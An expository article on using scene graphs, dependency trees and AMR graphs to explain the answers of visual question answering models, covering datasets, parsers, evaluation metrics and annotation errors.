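# Graphs as explanations of multimodal model answers

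## What it means to explain an answer with a graph

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image or a video. For example, a system might receive a photograph of a kitchen with the question "Is the kettle on the stove?" These systems are multimodal models, meaning that they take in more than one medium. Most recent ones are vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images or video frames. A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden, as Hudson and Manning observed in *GQA* (2019), so a model can often be right without using the picture.

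A common explanation is a heat map laid over the image, bright in the regions that counted most in the model's computation. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021), in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, warned that such maps do not guarantee explanatory power, partly because models and people do not concentrate on the same areas. Heat maps also leave out relations. A map that is bright over a cup and a laptop does not show whether the cup's position to the left of the laptop affected the answer. A graph can include that relation, so it is more informative than a heat map but can also be wrong in more ways.

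### Nodes, edges and triples

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a scene graph, each node represents an object in the image, and each edge represents a relation between two objects, such as "on" or "holding". In *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs*, Chang, Ren and colleagues (2021) write a scene graph as $SG = (O, R, E)$, where $O$ is the set of objects, $R$ the set of relations and $E \subseteq O \times R \times O$ the set of edges. Each object $o_i = (c_i, A_i)$ has a category $c_i$, such as cup, and attributes $A_i$, such as red. Each edge is an ordered triple of subject, relation and object, such as (cup, left of, laptop). Swapping the cup and the laptop gives a different triple, which is false if the original is true.

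Take a photograph of a desk. On the desk stand a laptop, a red cup to the left of the laptop and a blue cup to its right, as the viewer sees them. A woman in the picture is holding a phone. The question is "What colour is the cup to the left of the laptop?" The full graph has six nodes and six edges:

| Node | Attribute | Edges that start at the node |
|---|---|---|
| cup | red | left of laptop; on desk |
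| cup | blue | right of laptop; on desk |
| laptop | none | on desk |
| desk | none | none |
| woman | none | holding phone |
| phone | none | none |

A subgraph is any part of a graph. The subgraph that would explain the answer "red" has two nodes, the red cup and the laptop, and a single edge between them, "left of". It excludes the desk, the blue cup, the woman and the phone.

Some answering systems compute directly on a graph. A graph neural network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every node and updates it layer by layer from the vectors of the neighbouring nodes, a procedure known as message passing. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (2026) gives the general form:

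$$x_u^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{UPD}_t\left(x_u^{(t)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_t\left(\{\!\{x_v^{(t)} \mid v \in N(u)\}\!\}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_u^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $u$ at layer $t$, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function AGG merges the neighbours' vectors regardless of order, for example by adding them, and UPD combines the result with the node's own vector. After one layer, the laptop's vector contains information from both cups and the desk. After two layers, each cup's vector contains information from the other cup.

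In this form the formula has no place for the name of a relation. The laptop's update would include the two cups only as one red neighbour and one blue neighbour, which is not enough to answer the question about left and right. Zhang and Chao (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Leveraging Scene Graphs for Visual Question Answering*, therefore use a network that also keeps a vector for each edge and one global vector that initially holds the question. The network updates each edge from its own vector, its two nodes and the global vector. It then updates each node from the average of its incoming edges, and finally the global vector from the averages over all edges and all nodes. The answer comes from the global vector, whose averages include the woman and the phone even though no chain of edges connects them to the cups.

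### Visual Genome and GQA

Most experiments with scene graphs rely on two linked datasets whose original annotations came from people rather than a program. For *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues had crowd workers describe regions of 108,077 photographs in short phrases, about fifty per image. A phrase such as "man jumping over a fire hydrant" yields two objects and a relation, which form a small graph of that region. The region graphs are then combined into the scene graph of the image. An image has on average 35 objects, 26 attributes and 21 relations. (*Visual Genome* also draws attributes and relations as nodes, so its version of the desk graph would have fourteen nodes with the same content.) Because 21 relations are too few to connect 35 objects, a scene graph with these averages has at least fourteen separate pieces, and many objects have no recorded relation to anything.

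Hudson and Manning built the question-answering dataset GQA on these graphs. They merged synonyms, corrected typing errors and removed odd edges such as (woman, in, shirt), which left a vocabulary of 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They also added edges for relative position, such as "to the left of", where they could determine it safely. With about 5,000 more graphs for a hidden test set, GQA covers 113,018 images.

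A program generated 22.7 million questions by filling 524 sentence patterns with objects, attributes and relations from the scene graphs. Hudson and Manning reduced these to a balanced set of 1.7 million, in which the most common answers are less dominant. In their 2019 tests, a network given only the question, without the image, still guessed about 41% of the answers correctly, compared with 54% for the best model and 89% for people.

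Each GQA question has a functional program, a list of the steps that lead from the graph to the answer. For the desk question, the steps would be to select the laptop, follow the "left of" edge to the cup, and look up the cup's colour. These steps use two nodes and one edge, which is why the explanation is exactly that subgraph. But the program describes one correct way to reach the answer, and a network that returns "red" may have reached it another way.

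GQA's questions come from its graphs, so a graph normally contains what its questions require. It may not contain what a freely written question requires. Zhang and Chao cite an early study of Visual Genome in which the human-annotated graphs were enough to answer only 40% of the questions, even assuming perfect reasoning, though that study counted a question as answerable only if the answer exactly matched names in the graph. Annotators also miss things. Hudson and Manning concede that Visual Genome cannot guarantee full coverage, and they ran object detectors over the images before generating any question that needed an object to be absent or to be the only one of its kind. The desk question is one of these, since "the cup to the left of the laptop" presupposes that there is only one such cup.

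### Four roles for a graph

A graph can stand in several different relations to an answer, and the claim that it explains the answer changes with them.

In some systems, the graph is the only information about the image that the answering network receives. Tilli and Vu (2024), in *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, give their network GQA's human-annotated graph instead of the photograph, and the network selects a subgraph as part of producing its answer. Zhang and Chao ran some of their tests the same way, with a choice among seven answers. Without the image, their network scored 43.3% with no graph, 57.9% with a machine-made graph, and 60.5% with a human-annotated graph. Such a network cannot have used visual details that the graph lacks, but it may have used any part of the graph, or only the wording of the question.

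A large model can also read a graph as text, or write one, before it answers. Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, merge the graphs of successive views from a walk through a simulated house into one text, grouped by room. A vision-language model then receives that text with the question, the answer options and a blank image. In Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Scene Graph Thinking*, the model writes the nodes itself, listing objects in its reasoning by name, with their positions in the image and estimated depths, before it gives the answer. A graph that a model writes is an output, like the answer, and writing it first does not establish that the answer came from it. The model could also use the whole photograph.

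Other graphs come from a separate procedure that runs after the model has answered. *GNNExplainer* (2019) takes a trained graph neural network and one of its predictions, and searches for the subgraph and node features that most influenced that prediction. The procedure has to approximate because there are usually too many subgraphs to check. The desk graph allows only 63 non-empty selections of nodes, but a graph with 35 objects, the average in Visual Genome, allows more than 34 billion. The network itself used the full graph and selected no subgraph, so the explanation is a hypothesis about the network that has to be checked.

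Finally, a graph can serve as a standard for checking a model's explanation. In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked nine vision-language models spatial questions about GQA photographs and had them write out their reasoning. One of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged each model's reasoning by comparing it with the GQA scene graph, which the models did not have when they answered. Sousa and colleagues call one of the resulting scores faithfulness, a word that more often refers to what an answer depended on. The comparison can show whether the model's written reasons fit the scene, but not what its answer depended on, so the score is closer to groundedness, the degree to which an explanation is true of the image, video or text.

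### The argument in four premises

Suppose that a system answers "red" and displays (red cup, left of, laptop) as the reason. The display explains the answer only if four things hold:

1. The graph is true of the input.
2. The answer depended on the part shown.
3. Nothing outside that part mattered.
4. The labels mean to the model what they mean to the reader.

Anyone can check whether the graph is true by looking at the photograph, whatever the model did. The premise still requires the graph to be true of the photograph when the graph replaces the photograph as the network's input, because any graph is true of itself. Human annotation doesn't guarantee this, and Tilli and Vu list errors in GQA's graphs among the limitations of their study. The premise also doesn't require the graph to be complete. If the annotators had overlooked a second cup to the left of the laptop, every triple in the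 desk graph would still be true, but the question would have no single answer.

An answer depends on a subgraph if a different subgraph would have led to a different answer. If the left-hand cup had been green, for example, the answer should have been "green". But a network might answer "red" to every question about a cup because red was the most common colour for cups in its training data. Its answer about the desk would be correct and the subgraph shown with it would be true, but the subgraph would have played no part in producing the answer, so it would usually be described as not necessary.

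The claim that nothing else mattered needs the opposite test. If the question, the red cup, the laptop and the edge between them stay the same while the rest changes, the answer should still be "red". This property is usually called sufficiency. Explanations of this kind assume, as *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) puts it, that only one region of the graph is relevant and that the rest can be removed without affecting the prediction. The rest means the other nodes and edges when the graph is a network's only visual input, but it also includes every pixel when a vision-language model has the photograph as well.

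Neither of these two conditions implies the other. The network that always answers "red" trivially meets the condition that nothing else mattered, because nothing in the picture affects its answer. A different network might report the colour of whichever cup is not blue. Its answer depends on the part shown, since it changes to "green" if the red cup turns green. But if the blue cup turns white, the network has two candidates and may answer "white", and the two-node subgraph does not show this dependence on the blue cup. Methods differ in which condition they aim at. According to *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the objective behind *GNNExplainer* captures sufficiency, whereas a later variant, CF-GNNExplainer, seeks a change to the graph that flips the prediction.

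The premise about labels is easy to overlook because the labels are ordinary words. A reader takes "left of" to describe positions in space, but a graph neural network receives a vector for the phrase, and training determines how that vector affects the computation. A network might have learned only to match the word "left" in a question with the label "left of" on an edge. It would then answer the desk question correctly using only the relevant edge. A reader of (red cup, left of, laptop) also understands that the laptop is to the right of the cup, but this network may be unable to infer that. Hudson and Manning catalogued such entailments between questions (if X is above Y, then Y is below X) to test whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model answers the "left" question correctly but fails the matching "right" question on the same graph, it has not captured everything that a reader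 of the explanation understands by "left of".

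## Syntactic and semantic graphs from text

The text in visual question answering consists of the question, the answer options and any captions that describe the picture. Turning this text into a graph allows a piece-by-piece comparison with a graph of the image. But any error in the text carries over to its graph. If a caption mentions a green cup and the cup is red, even a perfect parser (a program that turns sentences into graphs) will produce a graph that describes the picture incorrectly.

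### One sentence, three graphs

Take the sentence "A red cup stands on the desk." Its dependency tree is a syntactic graph with one node for each word. The main verb, "stands", is the root. An edge labelled nsubj leads from it to its subject, "cup". "Red" depends on "cup" as an adjectival modifier (amod) and "A" as a determiner (det). "Desk" depends on "stands" because it gives the place (obl), and "on" and "the" depend on "desk" (case and det). That makes seven nodes and six edges. (Some systems that match text with images use a syntactic hypergraph instead, in which one edge can join more than two words.)

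Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a semantic graph, with concepts as nodes and roles as edges. On the pattern of an example from Choi, Heo and Zhang (2022), in *SGRAM*, the AMR of the sentence is:

```
(s / stand-01
   :ARG1 (c / cup :mod (r / red))
   :ARG2 (d / desk))
```

The letters name the nodes, and the number in "stand-01" identifies one sense of the verb. ARG1 is the thing that stands and ARG2 is the place. The AMR omits the articles, the tense and the word "on". A cup standing on a box and a cup standing in it could therefore get the same AMR.

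A textual scene graph has the same form as the scene graph of an image. Here it contains the objects cup and desk, the attribute (cup, red) and the triple (cup, stand on, desk). It keeps the preposition, but the verb is only part of an edge label. The desk graph in the previous section had (cup, on, desk), so even a correct parse may use different labels from the image's graph.

AMR is the least sensitive to wording. "The woman is holding a phone" and "A phone is being held by the woman" have different dependency trees but the same AMR. Scene graphs can vary with the wording. *FACTUAL* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) points out that (tennis player, hold, tennis racket) and (tennis racket, held by, tennis player) mean the same thing but don't match.

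### Negation, quantity and attachment

| Phrase | Dependency tree | AMR | Textual scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cup | "no" depends on "cup" | a :polarity edge with a minus sign | no cup node, or wrongly a cup |
| two cups | "two" depends on "cups" | one cup node with the quantity 2 | one cup node with the attribute "two", or two cup nodes |
| the woman by the desk with the phone | "phone" depends on "woman" or on "desk" | the same choice, with a role or concept for "with" | (woman, with, phone) or (desk, with, phone) |

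A scene graph can represent only what is present. The correct graph of "There is no cup on the desk" contains only the desk, so it is identical to the graph of a sentence that mentions nothing but the desk. Li and colleagues found that parsers that work from dependency trees can make a worse error, turning "without leaves" into a graph that contains leaves.

AMR records negation as an ordinary edge. *Separating Argument Structure from Logical Structure in AMR* (2019) notes that this would allow the inference from "Mary did not leave" to "Mary left". This is a problem for explanations because they are usually subgraphs. An AMR subgraph that omits the :polarity edge means the opposite of the sentence, whereas any part of a true scene graph is also true.

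A graph can represent "two cups" with one node or two. It needs two nodes to show that one cup is red and the other blue, but copying nodes can introduce false relations. Li and colleagues point out that for "three men reading books", the copying method gives each man his own book, though the phrase could also describe three men reading two books.

The phrase "the woman by the desk with the phone" is also ambiguous, since either the woman or the desk could have the phone. A parser has to choose one reading, and the finished graph doesn't show that there was another. In the desk photograph the woman is holding the phone, so (woman, with, phone) is correct, but the phrase alone isn't enough to determine that. For this reason, Li and colleagues gave their annotators the image along with each caption.

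### How parsers produce triples, and how well

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) is a method for grading machine-written captions by their content rather than their wording. It runs a dependency parser on the caption, simplifies expressions of quantity, resolves pronouns and handles plurals. It then applies nine rules to the tree. One turns an amod edge into an attribute, so "red cup" becomes (cup, red). A further rule makes every noun an object, even if it has no relation to anything, so "no cup" wrongly adds a cup to the graph.

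The score compares two graphs as sets of tuples. If $T_c$ is the set from the graph under test, $T_r$ the set from the reference graph, and $\otimes$ returns the tuples that match, then

$$P = \frac{|T_c \otimes T_r|}{|T_c|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T_c \otimes T_r|}{|T_r|}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Synonyms count as matches, but a triple with one wrong element scores zero. The example sentence gives four tuples: (cup), (desk), (cup, red) and (cup, stand on, desk). If a parser outputs "blue" instead of "red", three of the four tuples still match, so $P$, $R$ and $F$ are all 0.75, even though anyone using the graph to answer a question about colour would get the wrong answer.

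Researchers have since used this F-score to judge parsers. Choi and colleagues built a parser, SGRAM, that replaces the hand-written rules with two trained language models. The first, SPRING, converts the caption into an AMR. SGRAM writes the AMR out as a line of text, and the second model, T5, converts it into objects, attributes and triples. Because the AMR has dropped "on", T5 has to infer it from which objects usually stand on others. On region descriptions from Visual Genome, SGRAM scored 0.61, against 0.45 for the SPICE parser. Choi and colleagues concluded that AMR captures the meaning of a caption better than a dependency tree does.

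That comparison changed two things at once, since SGRAM added both AMR and a trained language model. Li and colleagues later compared a closely related AMR parser from the same group with a T5 model that converts captions directly to graphs. The T5 model had a higher F-score, so the language model probably accounts for more of SGRAM's gain than AMR does. In the table below, "complete" and "correct" are the rates three students assigned when checking the graphs by hand.

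| Parser | F-score, random captions | F-score, longer captions | Complete | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE rules | 0.56 | 0.38 | 49% | 57% |
| AMR, then T5 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 31% | 71% |
| T5 without AMR | 0.74 | 0.61 | 28% | 86% |
| T5 trained on Visual Genome, then FACTUAL | 0.93 | 0.82 | 92% | 93% |

Much of the improvement in the last row comes from better data. In a hand-checked sample, Li and colleagues judged only 37% of Visual Genome's own graphs complete and 29% correct, so a parser's low score against these graphs may be due more to flaws in the references than to the parser. They had people re-annotate 40,369 captions, choosing from fixed lists of verbs and prepositions. The F-scores in the last row use these new references, while the other three rows use older ones, so the hand check is the fairer comparison. On a stricter measure, the share of captions with every fact right,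 the best parser scored 80% on random captions and 42% on longer ones.

Long descriptions remain hard to parse. *DiscoSG* (Lin, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested parsers on image descriptions that averaged nine sentences. Parsing each sentence separately with a FACTUAL-trained model, then merging nodes with the same name, scored 0.49. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o scored 0.53 after seeing three examples, and 0.73 after further training on 300 graphs by expert annotators. A much smaller system, in which one model drafts the graph and another deletes and adds triples, scored 0.67. Even with the further training, GPT-4o made at least one error of overall coherence in 81% of its graphs, as judged by GPT-4o without that training.

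Language models are better at reading such graphs than at writing them. In *LLM Meets Scene Graph*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models stories about everyday actions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly answered 91% of questions about ready-made graphs, compared with 88% for people. When writing the graph of a single action, Claude had an F-score of 0.68, compared with 0.83 for people. When one description covered several actions, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.76. Both this test and Lin's used models from 2024, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

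AMR parsers have their own metric, Smatch. Node names in an AMR are arbitrary, so Smatch searches for the one-to-one mapping between the nodes of two graphs that gives the highest F-score over nodes and edges. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), SPRING scored highest of the parsers compared, at 0.84. Two general language models without special training did so poorly that the study excluded them from further analysis. With training, such models come close to the specialised parsers, whose best result in *Evaluation of Finetuned LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025) was 0.85.

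A parse can get a high Smatch score despite a serious error. The AMR of "A cup stands on the desk" has three nodes and two edges, and the AMR of "No cup stands on the desk" adds a :polarity edge. A parser that misses the "no" gets five of the six items right and adds no wrong ones, so its F-score is 0.91 for a graph that means the opposite. *An Incremental Parser for Abstract Meaning Representation* (2016) therefore proposed a separate score for negation.

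### AMR from images

AMR was designed for sentences, but captions offer a way to apply it to pictures. Abdelsalam, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Semantic Parsing*, started from photographs that each had five human-written captions. They ran SPRING on every caption and merged the five AMRs into one graph, which they call a meta-AMR, as follows:

1. Pool the nodes of all five graphs.
2. Go through the edges, and add each one if its label is among the twenty most frequent and no edge yet joins the same two nodes.
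3. Keep only the largest connected piece.
4. Replace specific nouns with commoner, more general ones, such as "salmon" with "fish".

The merged graphs then served as training data for a model that receives only the image and writes the AMR itself.

Merging can create errors that no single caption contains. Suppose one caption of the desk photograph mentions a red cup on the desk and another mentions a blue cup beside the laptop. If merging combines nodes with the same name, the graph will show a single cup that is both red and blue. The second step also makes the merged graph depend on the order of the captions, because it keeps only the first edge between two nodes. The same risks arise when *Fine-Grained Captioning of Long Videos through Scene Graph Consolidation* (2025) parses a caption for each frame of a video and merges the graphs.

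The image model's meta-AMRs scored at most 0.39 on Smatch. A version that wrote the AMR of a single caption scored 0.52 when compared with the closest of the five captions. Both scores are far below what parsers achieve on text, and the reference AMRs were also machine-made. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that the model was best at naming events (such as a baseball game), which scene graphs largely leave out. It was weak on quantities, attributes and geometric relations, and answering the desk question requires the last two.

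### A graph written without seeing the video

*Less is More* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph from only the question and its answer options, whereas all the methods so far use text that describes the picture. The system answers multiple-choice questions about long videos. It groups near-identical frames and keeps one from each group, which cuts 32 frames to about four. Separately, a language model receives the question and options, but no frames, and lists the main objects and "all plausible relationships" between them. The answering model then gets the remaining frames, the question and this list, labelled "Objects in video context".

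The example in their prompt shows the difficulty. A woman in a red shirt opens a fridge with a key, and the question is whether she takes out a bottle of milk or a green apple. The model graph includes (woman, opens, fridge), which restates the question. It also lists both the milk and the apple as objects, though the wrong option may not appear in the video. It includes (fridge, temporal, milk) but no matching triple for the apple, which amounts to guessing the answer.

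Adding the graph nevertheless raised accuracy. These are the results for GPT-4o on VideoMME, a benchmark of questions about videos of different lengths:

| Input besides the question and options | Short videos | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 35.4% | 42.7% | 43.9% |
| graph | 60.4% | 54.3% | 51.1% |
| about four frames | 57.1% | 51.6% | 53.7% |
| frames and graph | 65.4% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

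The graph added between 1.3 and 8.3 percentage points when the model also had the frames. Without frames, it added 25 points on short videos, more than the frames did. GPT-4o scored 82% on the short videos of another benchmark, LongVideoBench, with the graph and no video, and 64% with frames and no graph.

The language model that wrote the graph had no information about the particular video, so none of this gain can come from such information. Writing the graph may help by setting out what the question asks, and it lets the language model work through the question before the answering model has to reply with a single letter. The graph may also pass on a guess about which option is most likely, as in the fridge example. Testing a graph that gives every option the same relations would help to separate these explanations.

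Wang and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to their claim that the improvement is consistent across all settings. The graph lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open model, from 68% to 62% on LongVideoBench's short videos with a different method of choosing the initial frames.

They also checked 100 of the graphs by hand and found 98% of the objects and 96% of the relations accurate. Since they describe the graph as a decomposition of the question, these figures are best read as measuring accuracy about the text, not whether the milk was in the fridge. The rise in GPT-4o's accuracy is good evidence that many of its answers depended on the graph, so the second premise of the argument may well hold. The first premise fails if a reader takes the graph for a description of the video, as its label suggests.

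## Scene graphs from images

A graph built from the question alone may not describe the picture. To satisfy the argument's first premise, that the graph is true of the input, a method has to build the graph from the image. Such methods have improved, but on a widely used benchmark the best still miss more than half of the relations that people annotated. The annotations also contain errors, which makes it harder to tell how often a predicted graph is false.

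### From pixels to triples

The usual procedure, as Chang and colleagues describe it, has four steps:

1. An object detector draws a box around each object and computes a feature vector from the contents of the box.
2. A classifier assigns each box a category, such as cup.
3. The program forms every ordered pair of objects. For each pair, another classifier estimates how likely each relation in a fixed list is, using the two categories, the two feature vectors and the features of the region that covers both boxes.
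4. The program scores every triple, often by multiplying its confidence in the subject, the relation and the object, and keeps the triples with the highest scores.

The desk photograph has six objects and therefore 30 ordered pairs. With a list of 50 relations, there are 1,500 candidate triples, of which only six are in the desk graph. If $B$ stands for the boxes, $O$ for the categories and $R$ for the relations, the probability of a scene graph $SG$ given an image $I$ is

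$$P(SG \mid I) = P(B \mid I)\; P(O \mid B, I)\; P(R \mid B, O, I)$$

Errors in the early factors carry over to the later ones. If the detector labels the laptop a book, no relation classifier can recover (cup, left of, laptop). Some newer methods predict categories and relations together, which replaces the last two factors with $P(O, R \mid B, I)$.

The categories of two objects are a strong clue to the relation between them. Without the categories, a classifier may mistake a dog sitting in a car for (dog, driving, car), an example from Chang and colleagues. But a classifier that relies too heavily on the categories may output (cup, on, desk) for a cup that someone is holding above the desk.

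### Open vocabularies and models that write graphs

A classifier with a fixed list of relations can't output any others. Open-vocabulary methods try to remove this limit. *Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two families. Embedding-matching methods convert a pair of objects and the name of each relation into vectors in the same space, then choose the name nearest to the pair, so adding a relation requires only its name. Generative methods have a vision-language model write the relations as text.

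Xiao and colleagues combine the two. Their vision-language model writes a short rationale about a pair of objects, covering such things as position and posture, and names a relation. A second model converts this text into a vector $\mathbf{e}$ and compares it with a vector $\mathbf{c}_k$ for each relation $k$:

$$s_k = \frac{\mathbf{e}^{\top}\mathbf{c}_k}{\lVert \mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{c}_k\rVert}$$

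The relation with the highest score goes into the graph. Training rewards rationales that differ from those written for other pairs. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this reward doesn't measure whether a rationale matches the image, so a distinctive rationale can still be false.

A prompt can also request the whole graph at once. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) print such a prompt in full in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* The model must first identify the room, then list every visible object from a list of 106 types, and then add edges from a list of nine spatial relations such as "behind" and "touching". It must not invent hidden objects. The model they used had already learned to write scene graphs.

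*SGG-R³* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such training. Its 3-billion-parameter model lists the categories in the image, then gives a box for each object, and finally writes the relations. The model learned first from example graphs and then by reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for rare relations. Because human annotators mark few relations per image, Feng and colleagues used a larger model to propose more relations for the example graphs. They concede that some of these additions may be false.

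### Recall@K and mean Recall@K

Let $G$ be the set of triples in the human-annotated graph and $P_K$ the $K$ predicted triples with the highest scores. Recall@K is the share of annotated triples that the method found:

$$R@K = \frac{|G \cap P_K|}{|G|}$$

A triple matches only if its three labels are correct and each of its two boxes overlaps its annotated box enough that the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together.

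Mean Recall@K computes the same share separately for each relation, then averages over the set $C$ of relations. With $G_p$ for the annotated triples that have relation $p$,

$$mR@K = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} \frac{|G_p \cap P_K|}{|G_p|}$$

Benchmarks compute these scores over thousands of images, but the desk graph is enough to show the difference. Suppose a model finds every object but labels every relation "on". Its six top-ranked triples are the three correct ones plus (phone, on, desk), (woman, on, desk) and (phone, on, laptop).

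| Relation | Annotated triples | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| left of | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| right of | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| holding | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Recall@6 is 3/6, or 50%, while mean Recall@6 is the average of the last column, 25%. Real datasets are more imbalanced. *NICEST* (2022) gives an example in which "on" is 38 times as frequent as "sitting on". If a test contained only these two relations in that proportion, a model that always chose "on" could reach a Recall of 97% and a mean Recall of 50%. On a benchmark with 50 relations, the same model's mean Recall could not exceed 2%.

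Neither score penalises false triples directly. If a method can give each pair only one relation, the desk photograph yields at most 30 triples, so Recall@100 includes them all. A model could list the six correct triples and 24 false ones and still score 100%. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) attributes the higher Recall@K of older methods partly to their ranking of many candidates. It therefore also reports precision, the share of predicted triples that are correct.

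Precision matters more for an explanation, because the reader takes every displayed triple as a fact. But raising it can mean discarding most of the graph. In *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026), a filter on 312 spatial relations predicted by the model BLIP-2 kept 62% of them at 70% precision, but only 12% at 84% precision. Other machine-made graphs are more accurate. Yang and colleagues found that 92.9% of the edges were accurate in the graphs they built for *Scene Graph Thinking*. Even at that rate, a graph with ten edges would have only about a 48% chance of containing no false edges if errors were independent.

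### Results on the standard benchmarks

VG150 is a version of Visual Genome with 150 object categories and 50 relations. PSG, a newer dataset, has 133 categories and 56 relations. Feng and colleagues compiled the scores below, which are percentages at $K = 100$ for methods that received only the image.

| Method | VG150 Recall | VG150 mean Recall | PSG Recall | PSG mean Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
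| HiLo (2023) | 29.2 | 17.6 | 51.4 | 40.9 |
| OvSGTR (2024) | 41.3 | 8.8 | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| DSGG (2024) | 38.5 | 17.3 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| OwSGG (2025), prompting without training | 3.2 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Feng and colleagues (2026) | 36.0 | 14.8 | 52.5 | 44.3 |

The 2026 model leads on PSG, but specialised networks from 2023 and 2024 remain ahead on VG150. Feng and colleagues think this is because those networks check every pair of objects, while a model that writes text does not. OvSGTR resembles the model that only predicts "on", with the highest Recall on VG150 and one of the lowest mean Recalls. Feng's model has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It found 37% of the triples with common relations, 16% of those with moderately common ones and 8% of those with rare ones. The table omits the largest commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

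In a more controlled comparison, Xiao and colleagues kept the boxes, categories and pairs from ACC, a 2025 method, and replaced only the step that chooses the relation. Recall@100 on VG150 fell from 28.5% to 23.0%, while mean Recall@100 rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. Most of that rise came from a vision-language model not trained for the task. On the 15 relations withheld from training, mean Recall was 8.0%.

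Many of the remaining errors come from object detection. Given human-drawn boxes, a slightly different version of Xiao's system reached 51% Recall and 26% mean Recall, though with a different set of withheld relations.

### Errors in the human annotations

These scores treat the annotations as the truth. *The Devil is in the Labels* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes three faults in Visual Genome's annotations. Annotators often chose a vague relation where a more exact one would fit. They chose at random between synonyms, so that one man "has" a shirt and another is "with" a shirt. They also left true relations unmarked. *Not All Relations are Equal* (2021) notes that the standard datasets assume one relation per ordered pair of objects, even when several are true. If the annotators of the desk photograph had written (woman, holding, phone), the prediction (woman, looking at, phone)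 would count as an error even if she was looking at it.

Some annotations are true but give a reader almost no information. According to *Fine-Grained is Too Coarse* (2023), relations between a whole and its part, such as (man, has, head), make up 55% of the occurrences of VG150's 25 most frequent relations. A model can output such a triple from the man alone. It satisfies the first premise, but it is poor evidence that the model detected a relation.

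Other annotations are wrong. *DeiSAM* (2024) used Visual Genome to build a test in which a system must find the objects that fit a description. Manual inspection revealed an example whose faulty graph led to two missing target objects and an incorrect one. The paper also reports that different versions of Visual Genome have quite different distributions of relations.

GQA has cleaner names than Visual Genome but many of the same gaps. Hudson and Manning checked for missed objects using detectors trained on Visual Genome, so the detectors may miss the same kinds of object that its annotators tended to miss.

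### The same questions with annotated and predicted graphs

Another way to test a predicted graph is to see how many questions a network can answer from it. Damodaran, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Understanding the Role of Scene Graphs in Visual Question Answering*, 2021) and Souza, Aasan and colleagues (*SelfGraphVQA*, 2023) did this with GQA questions. The newest comparison, by Pandey and colleagues, uses simulated houses, where the simulator's records provide an exact graph. The table also includes Zhang and Chao's 2019 results. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

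| Study | Annotated or exact graph | Predicted graph | Predicted graph, network trained on annotated ones | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Chao, 2019 | 60.5 | 57.9 | – | 43.3 |
| Damodaran and colleagues, 2021 | 94.5 | 52.9 | 46.1 | 39.8 |
| Souza and colleagues, 2023 | 94.8 | 54.0 | 29.7 | – |
| Pandey and colleagues, 2026 | 83.4 | 75.9 | – | 64.8 |

(Damodaran's question-only figure comes from a simpler network and a different set of questions. Souza's 54.0 comes from a modified version of the network that scored 94.8.)

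Annotated graphs gave higher accuracy than predicted ones by about 40 points on GQA, but by under 3 points in Zhang and Chao's test. GQA's questions come from its annotated graphs, so those graphs contain the facts needed to answer them, under the expected names. Zhang and Chao instead used multiple-choice questions written by people. The GQA gap therefore probably overstates how much less accurately the predicted graphs described the images. On questions about number, Zhang and Chao's predicted graphs did better than the annotated ones (63.4% to 59.4%) when the network also had the image. They suggest that detectors catch small objects that annotators skip.

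Some of the GQA gap also arises because a network trained on clean annotated graphs performs poorly on noisy ones, as the drop to 29.7% shows. Training on predicted graphs reverses part of the drop. Wording also contributes to the gap. Souza and colleagues show a case in which "liquid" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "beverage".

But Damodaran's predicted graphs had serious faults. They contained about 13 of the 16 objects in an average annotated graph. They included most of the correct attributes but also many false ones, so a grey phone might also be labelled blue and brown. Typically, only one or two edges matched those in the annotated graph. Removing the names of the relations cut accuracy from 94.5% to 85.1% with annotated graphs but made no difference with predicted ones. If someone had shown a predicted relation as the reason for an answer, both premises would have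 been doubtful.

Incomplete graphs account for only some of the errors. The method in *Scene Graph Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (2020) correctly answered only 53% of open questions whose answer was in the predicted graph. When *Find The Gap* (2024) replaced annotated graphs with predicted ones, accuracy at retrieving the relevant triples fell from 60% to about 19%.

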